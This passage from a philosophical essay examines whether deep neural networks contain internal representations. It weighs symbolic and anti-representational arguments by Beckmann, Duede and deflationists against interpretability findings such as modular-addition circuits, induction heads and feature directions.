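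*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found a CKA similarity of 0.864 among untrained ones but only 0.612 among trained ones. High similarity therefore doesn't require learning. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the shared statistics of the data. But trained networks might still share learned structure. Untrained networks largely pass on the structure of their inputs, and training could replace some of the resulting similarity with a smaller amount that reflects something the networks have learned. The source of similarity is also in question when networks are compared with brains. Poldrack describes networks whose similarities between images closely matched those in the monkey visual system, even though training used no brain data. However, the monkey visual system had partly inspired the networks'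 design.

Shi and colleagues also prove that the training method alone can determine whether distances match. Their simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and rebuilds it using only weighted sums. As with the matrix A, one layer can stretch the activations and the next can undo it. Under an idealised form of training, the initial weights determine how much stretching remains, and more data won't make two runs match. With weight decay, a penalty for large weights, the difference disappears as the amount of data grows.

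They also analyse two training objectives that produce the same order of distances but different distances. At one setting, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 under one objective become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.90 under the other. Every item has the same neighbours in both networks, but CKA is below 1. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that two networks represent the world differently, nor does a high score necessarily mean that they capture its real structure. These proofs concern very simple models, and results from ordinary trained networks contradicted several of their predictions.

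Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about the structures in scientific theories. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and science finds them, while structural idealists hold that people construct them to organise and predict. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, used this distinction to classify five papers on neural networks, counting three as structural idealism and none as structural realism. Five papers are too few to describe a field, and one person classified them all. The platonic hypothesis, which was not among the five, is strongly realist. The distinction is still useful because, as Culcu notes, realism predicts that networks with different designs will converge. The rival explanation also predicts convergence when the data and training are similar, so the informative comparisons are between networks that share neither.

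Designers can also build a likeness to the world into a network before training. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, gives the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design pushes the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Kieval argues that such constraints give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think what the network learns will track the real structure of proteins. A general-purpose network without these constraints gives them less reason, even if its predictions are accurate.

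Like Duede, Kieval mainly asks whether scientists can use a network as a model of something else. He doubts that probes and interventions can establish this, because finding out how a network uses its activations doesn't by itself give scientists a model they can reason with. But he also writes that "the network itself thus serves as the user" of what it learns. On that view, a network could fail as a scientific model of harbours and still use its activations to stand for the water in them.

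## Arguments that deep networks have no internal representations

The most radical sceptics hold that nothing inside a network stands for anything. Duede accepts that hidden activity has a representational role in some sense but denies that particular units or layers are about particular things. Deflationists use the word "representation" for convenience but deny that it describes any fact beyond causes and correlations.

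### The argument from symbols

Beckmann and colleagues direct their argument at cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, like those of a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape). The machine's builder decides what a 1 in a given cell means, so the mark stands for something in the world and the machine's operations on it can be understood as steps in reasoning about that thing. Their first premise, that a representation is a symbol that stands for an entity, comes from this view.

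The second premise is that neural networks compute without anyone assigning such meanings. In the boat classifier, people decided that the input numbers stand for colours and that one output stands for "boat", but nobody decided what the units in between should stand for. Computation therefore seems possible without representation.

The third premise is that nobody can break a trained network's activity down into operations on symbols. Beckmann and colleagues call this "non-decomposability", a term they prefer to "uninterpretability" because they accept that some layers are more sensitive to certain patterns, such as edges. Knowing this doesn't let anyone restate the network's calculation as a series of symbolic steps.

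They conclude that the usual story, in which early layers extract features and late layers reason with them, comes from philosophy and not from the technology. One example is a textbook that explains hidden layers by saying that our brain "thinks in terms of edges and contours". They trace such remarks to a view they call neuro-representationalism, according to which the brain builds a model of the physical world and we experience only that model.

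Beckmann and colleagues deny that the usefulness of embeddings shows that networks contain representations. They argue that an embedding belongs to one photograph, not to a general property such as containing water. It also doesn't stand one-to-one for the photograph, because nobody can recover the photograph exactly from the embedding. And since the engineer chooses which layer to take the embedding from and which new task to use it for, they say it is a representation for the engineer rather than for the network.

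The first point is true of a whole activation vector, but a claim about a water direction concerns something that the vectors of many photographs share. The point about recovery would also imply that a street map doesn't represent its town, since nobody could rebuild the town exactly from the map. The last point is much stronger, and answering it requires intervening on the network itself.

### Trained habit as an alternative

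Beckmann and colleagues propose thinking of a trained network as having something like a habit. They take the idea from phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued that a blind man who is used to his cane feels objects at its tip. With practice, he no longer has to work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the object's shape from the cane's position, as a cognitivist would say he does.

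Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and long-standing critic of symbolic AI, argued similarly that people who know a city find their way around it without consulting an internal map. On his view, what they have learned changes how the streets look to them, so that they feel drawn to take the right turning. He concluded that "the best model of the world is the world itself", and he welcomed neural networks as a demonstration that past experience can shape present action without stored memories.

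The comparison with networks works well in some respects. Each training example slightly changes the same weights instead of being stored separately. Beckmann and colleagues add that a network trained only on upright faces fails when the faces are upside down. People also find inverted faces strange, whereas a system with a symbolic description of the face could just reverse the rotation. For imagination, they point to DeepDream, which changes an image until it strongly activates an image classifier's output for some label. The classifier stores no picture of a dog, but the processes that recognise dogs can help to produce one.

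This describes the weights well, but the dispute about representation is mostly about activations. A system with habits in its weights could still have states that stand for things while it acts on those habits. The failure on inverted faces doesn't count against this either, since it might only mean that the network's states represent upright faces.

Dreyfus's slogan also applies only to a system that can consult the world. Unlike a driver, who can look at the street again, the Othello network never had a board to look at. The colour of the disc on a square depends on the moves made since someone first played there, so a habit of responding to the list of moves would have to produce something that serves in place of the board. When researchers edited it, the network gave the legal moves for the edited board. It is hard to describe this result without saying what the thing they edited stood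 in for.

### Whether a representation has to be a symbol

The preprint is titled *Rejecting Cognitivism*, but the version published in *Minds and Machines*, *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, is more cautious. In it, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) say that theirs is not the only valid approach to neural networks. They also quote, in a footnote, Francisco Varela, a founder of the enactive approach to the mind. Varela regarded the notion of representation as "relatively uncontroversial" but disputed the further claim that representations take the form of a symbolic code.

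With that footnote, the argument shows at most that networks don't run on a symbolic code. Someone could accept that and still think that networks have representations, such as a direction that represents water. Neither a map nor the state that makes a frog snap at a fly is a string of symbols, but most philosophers in this debate count at least one of them as a representation.

The second premise has a similar weakness. Nobody assigned meanings to the hidden units, but the same is true of monkeys' alarm calls. Beckmann and colleagues consider the objection that any network can run on a Turing machine. They answer that the numbers on the tape would still stand for nothing, because the person who set up the machine didn't choose what they stand for. This answer makes somebody's choice the only source of meaning. Accounts like Dretske's and Millikan's are meant to explain how learning or selection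 could be another source, and the premise assumes without argument that they fail.

They also argue that a cognitivist can never check whether a representation matches the world, since on the cognitivist's own view we only have access to our representations. Even if this argument has force for a mind examining itself, it has little for a researcher examining a network, because she can compare the photograph, the activation and the label.

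Beckmann and colleagues also reject unconscious symbols in human thinking, and reserve the word "representation" for conscious acts such as picturing an absent friend. So anyone who believes that a rat's hippocampus represents places, even though the rat isn't picturing anything, disagrees with them about brains as well as networks.

### The older quarrel about symbols

The connectionists of the 1980s, who built the ancestors of today's networks, mostly wanted to replace one kind of representation with another. In a distributed representation, as Hinton described it in 1984, each unit helps represent many items, and each item corresponds to a pattern across units. Paul Smolensky called the level of these patterns "subsymbolic". At this level, single units have no everyday meaning, although whole patterns may.

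In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn classed connectionists as representationalists. They objected that the representations in connectionist networks had the wrong structure, not that the networks lacked representations. Anyone who can think that a boat is on a trailer can also think that a trailer is on a boat. A symbolic system explains this easily, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in different positions. A network that merely activates "boat" and "trailer" together has the same state for both thoughts. If a network does represent parts and their positions, they argued, it is only a new way of building a symbolic system.

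Smolensky's answer was a way of putting positions into a vector. Give each item a vector and each position a vector, multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, and add the results. With boat = (1, 0), trailer = (0, 1), top = (1, 0) and bottom = (0, 1), the two scenes come out as

boat on trailer: (1, 0, 0, 1)

trailer on boat: (0, 1, 1, 0)

In this simple case, each of the four units stands for one item in one position. With other vectors, every unit can help represent every item. Multiplying by the vector for "top" still recovers the item on top, as long as the position vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

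Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a vector exist only in the theorist's description. They argued that the network contains only the sum, so the boat part can't cause anything by itself. At the time, researchers could largely only argue about this, but they can now swap one component of an activation for another and test whether the later layers respond to it separately. In the best cases, they do. A network that passed such tests for both items and positions would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for structure, although they would probably then call it a symbolic system.

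If distributed patterns count as representations without being symbols, the first premise of the 2023 argument is false. If they count as symbols, whether networks have any symbols is an empirical question, and the argument depends entirely on its third premise.

### Whether the activity still resists decomposition

Beckmann and colleagues wrote that decomposition was impossible "so far at least". Beckmann later co-wrote *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), which describes several cases in which researchers have since worked out the steps of a calculation.

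The most complete case is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

By examining the weights and deleting parts of the network, the researchers found out what it had learned. It turns each number into an angle, with one step on the dial equal to 360/113, or about 3.19°. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine and combines two numbers with the school formula

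cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

together with the matching one for the sine. Turning 55 steps and then 71 steps lands on the mark for 13 with no separate rule for the remainder. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum.

One dial would be too imprecise, because 12 scores 0.998 when 13 scores 1. The network therefore does the same calculation on five dials that turn at different speeds. On a dial that turns 20 times as fast, 12 would score only 0.44, but 30 would score 0.998. Only the right answer scores 1 on every dial, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

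The calculation divides into steps that a person can follow and check, and describing them requires saying which numbers the angles correspond to. The angles aren't symbols of the kind a Turing machine uses, since they vary continuously and nobody chose them. The third premise holds here only in this narrowest form, which matters little to whether the states represent anything.

Induction heads come closer to operations on symbols. They are pairs of attention modules that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later. An early module has already marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later module looks for a token with that mark and copies it. The procedure works equally well on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on any association between the two names. It is a general rule with variables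 that any token can fill, which is what people usually mean by a symbolic operation.

Large models are much messier, and Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms that mostly work in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, others determine that it ends in 5 or in 95, and together they give 95. In tests of logic, researchers found a circuit that processes the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can override it. Researchers have decomposed some calculations, a few of them almost completely, but most of what a large model does remains unexplained. The successful decompositions refute the claim that networks are inherently non-decomposable, but they don't support the opposite claim that everything in them will turn out to have a neat description.

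### What Beckmann's later paper changes

The later paper uses the vocabulary that the earlier one rejected. It says that language models form internal representations, which are directions that work somewhat like human concepts. Its main example is a direction that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. This direction was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

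Beckmann and Queloz accept that a specific response isn't enough and that a representation must also play a causal part in the model's behaviour, which the experiment supports. They also suggest that the strange self-description brings to mind the possibility of misapplying a concept. This is less convincing, because the researchers forced the activation to a value that no text produces, so any error was theirs. A misrepresentation would have to arise from the model's response to an input.

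Another objection is based on climate models. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, though someone with the right knowledge could find jet streams in its output. Nobody would say that the model understands jet streams, so perhaps finding the board in the Othello network's activations with a probe is not enough to show that the network understands the board.

Beckmann and Queloz reply by pointing to the success of linear probes and of the edited boards. They add their own finding that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so that a two-dimensional plot of them roughly reproduces the grid. The edits are the strongest evidence in this reply. The grid might partly come from the method, since Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of it in probes trained on random projections of the moves, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they haven't shown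 that the network relies on it.

The climate model example supports doubts about understanding more than doubts about representation. The model's wind variables represent winds because scientists designed them to, so a pattern in those variables could well represent a jet stream even though the model understands nothing.

The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, but some of the earlier view survives in it. Beckmann and Queloz write that a feature appears in activations but that the weights encode it, by disposing parts of the model to respond in certain ways, which is close to the idea of a habit. The motley mix they describe also has little in common with an orderly symbolic program. But the earlier paper found few technical or empirical reasons to speak of representations, whereas the later one describes a direction that the system "actively exploits". Evidence that appeared between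 the two papers has weakened the case that activations are representations only for the engineer, and one of the people who argued for that view now writes as if it were false.

### Duede on composition

Duede instead considers deep networks as scientific models. In a fine-grained model, most parts correspond to something in the thing modelled. For example, in a regression equation that predicts weight from height and age, each variable corresponds to something measurable. A highly idealised model may predict well although most of its parts correspond to nothing. Physicists have simulated flowing liquids with imaginary particles that hop around a grid, though real liquids contain no such grid. Duede places deep networks near the idealised end of this range, although their inputs and outputs do correspond to things in the world.

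Duede first disputes the idea that networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones. On this view, a layer that applies a function to the previous layer's output also combines the previous layer's concepts. Duede cites a study of a network that predicts how much energy a compound releases or absorbs when it forms. The researchers found that its first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They took this as evidence that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede argues that the inference is circular, because combining functions amounts to combining concepts only if the functions already had concepts as their values.

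Duede considers three ways of filling the gap. The first appeals to the resemblance between networks and the visual cortex, but the resemblance is limited, because the cortex has about ten times as many backward connections as forward ones and these networks have no backward connections. The second appeals to heatmaps that highlight an eagle's beak and white head, but such maps are compatible with many accounts of what the network responded to. The third is that each layer represents the one before it, as a photograph can show a painting of an orchard, so information about the orchard may survive a long series of copies. Duede answers that the photograph represents the painting and not the orchard, and that adversarial examples show how easily information gets lost between layers.

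The strongest reply is that the weights between neurons can support labels that were assigned on other evidence. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cars and receives input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite the car neuron when they are at the top of its receptive field and inhibit it when they are at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. The researchers had labelled the earlier neurons from the images that activate them. If those labels were only wishful thinking, there would be no reason to expect the weights to match the positions of windows and wheels on a car.

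Duede's claim that the evidence gives no good reason to assign contents to particular units is too strong for cases like the car circuit. This doesn't make him wrong about the general inference. A composition of functions could be a composition of concepts, but researchers have to show that for each circuit. They also chose the car circuit as an example, and its "wheel" and "window" labels are open to doubt, since a "wheel" neuron might respond to dark circles instead.

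### Duede on distribution

The second argument concerns distributed representation, which researchers often cite to explain why hidden contents are hard to find. Duede distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, each unit stands for a broad class, and the combination of active units picks out something specific, as a series of increasingly narrow biological groups picks out a species. He objects that this again assumes that individual units have contents.

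On the strong version, every unit and every weight takes part in representing everything. Duede compares this with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, so that changing any point of the signal affects every wave. If networks were like that, changing one weight would change what every unit contributes to every content. Training the same network again, or adding one training example, would redistribute everything. He concludes that a unit's content would depend so much on accidents of training that there is no reason to expect the unit to have any content.

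This argument is sound for single units in a fully distributed network, but it doesn't extend to directions. If the units of a layer are mixed with an invertible matrix, there can be no unit devoted to water even though information about water is still available along a direction. It also doesn't matter much that another training run would use a different direction, since English and Portuguese use different words for a boat and both words mean something.

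The comparison with Fourier transforms also works in reverse. A transform that spreads a single point over all the waves will gather a pure wave, which is spread over all the points, into a single number. In the network that adds on a dial, the structure was hard to see in the activity for each number taken separately. When researchers applied a Fourier transform, they saw clearly that a handful of frequencies accounted for nearly all of the network's computation. Information that looks spread everywhere in one description may be concentrated in another, and it takes an experiment to find out whether it is.

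Experiments also count against the strong version as a description of real networks. Tigges and colleagues switched off most of the expert neuron activations in a language model each time it ran, and its loss rose only slightly. Beckmann and Queloz report that Merullo and colleagues separated the weights that affect a model's loss across many kinds of text from those that matter only in special cases. Removing the special-case weights mostly stopped the model from reciting texts word for word and from answering factual questions from memory, but had little effect on its logical reasoning or its ability to answer from a supplied passage. If every weight contributed to every content, removing some weights could not have such selective effects.

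Duede anticipates the objection that brains are distributed and still represent things. He agrees that they do, but says we know this because people make their representations explicit by speaking and acting, not because anyone has found them in neural tissue. This clearly set people apart from the image networks and scientific models he had in mind. The contrast is less clear for a language model, which also produces reports, and in which researchers have changed a reported word by exchanging two internal directions. These reports can't settle the dispute, because part of the dispute is whether they count in the way that a person's do.

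The part of his position that remains is a rule about the burden of proof. A scientist who trains a network to predict the properties of materials, then infers a new chemical mechanism from a hidden layer, needs evidence about that layer beyond the network's accuracy and depth.

### The deflationary position

Deflationists accept the experimental results but deny that there is any further fact about what a feature represents. On this view, "the direction represents water" is a short way of saying that the direction correlates with water, that later layers respond to the direction, and that this helps explain the network's answers. Egan's treatment of content as a gloss is the best-known version of this view.

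Scientists use the word "representation" in different ways, which gives the position some support. *Use and usability* sorts these uses into three levels. At the first, a representation is a state that carries information; at the second, a state whose information a system could use; and at the third, a state that the system does use. None is more correct than the others, because they serve different research projects. At the first level, a cell in the visual cortex may represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture all at once. Researchers also can't describe some obvious mistakes at that level. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, but the state of her visual system carries as much information about where things are as before. A deflationist can say that researchers choose the level that suits their purpose, and therefore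 choose the content too.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on what researchers want to explain, just as biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules for different purposes. Many researchers instead look for the network's one true set of features, and treat it as a failure when a larger dictionary splits a feature into several. This pluralism doesn't imply deflationism, since organs and cells are equally real. The paper also reports a proposal closer to deflationism, from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein. They hold that a model's states can meet the requirements for belief to different degrees, and that the more fully they do, the more helpful it is to think of them as beliefs.

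It is hard to name an observation that would distinguish this position from realism, the view that a state's content is a fact about the network regardless of what anyone finds useful. Culcu discusses convergence between different designs, but this doesn't help much, because it bears mainly on whether the patterns are in the world and much less on whether a state is about them.

A realist will say that the angles in the network that adds on a dial represent numbers. This description certainly yields predictions. It implies that turning the angles for 55 forward by ten steps on every dial would raise the answer by ten, whichever of the 113 numbers is added to 55, so it predicts the results of 113 experiments.

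A deflationist can reply by doubling every label. Then 55 becomes 110, 71 becomes 29 (142 − 113) and 13 becomes 26. The sum is still right, because 110 + 29 = 139, and 139 − 113 = 26. Multiplying by any other whole number from 1 to 112 also works. The calculation on the dials therefore doesn't determine which number an angle stands for. The input and output tokens do, but only because people use "55" for a certain number.

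The realist's best answer is to give up the excess content and concede that perhaps nothing in this network is about numbers as opposed to marks on a dial. Regardless of anyone's interests, the network's state for one mark still leads to the results appropriate to that mark, and it would be the wrong state if it occurred in response to a different token. Someone who described the states as positions on a dial with 100 marks would make false predictions, even if she found the description useful. A deflationist who accepts this has accepted most of what realists such as Shea mean by representation.

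Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by comparing how well different labels predict a network's behavior. Suppose two teams study the direction that responded to the blue tarpaulin, in a network that also has to judge whether a car could cross the ground and whether a fish could live there. One team calls the direction "water" and the other calls it "smooth blue area". Before anyone runs the tests, each team predicts how raising and lowering the activation will change every answer. If the "water" team does better on all the tasks, including those the other team cares about most, the content isn't relative to what researchers want to explain. If the better label changes from task to task, the deflationist has the stronger case. If the two labels never lead to different predictions about the network, a realist should say that the direction's content is no more specific than what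 the labels have in common.
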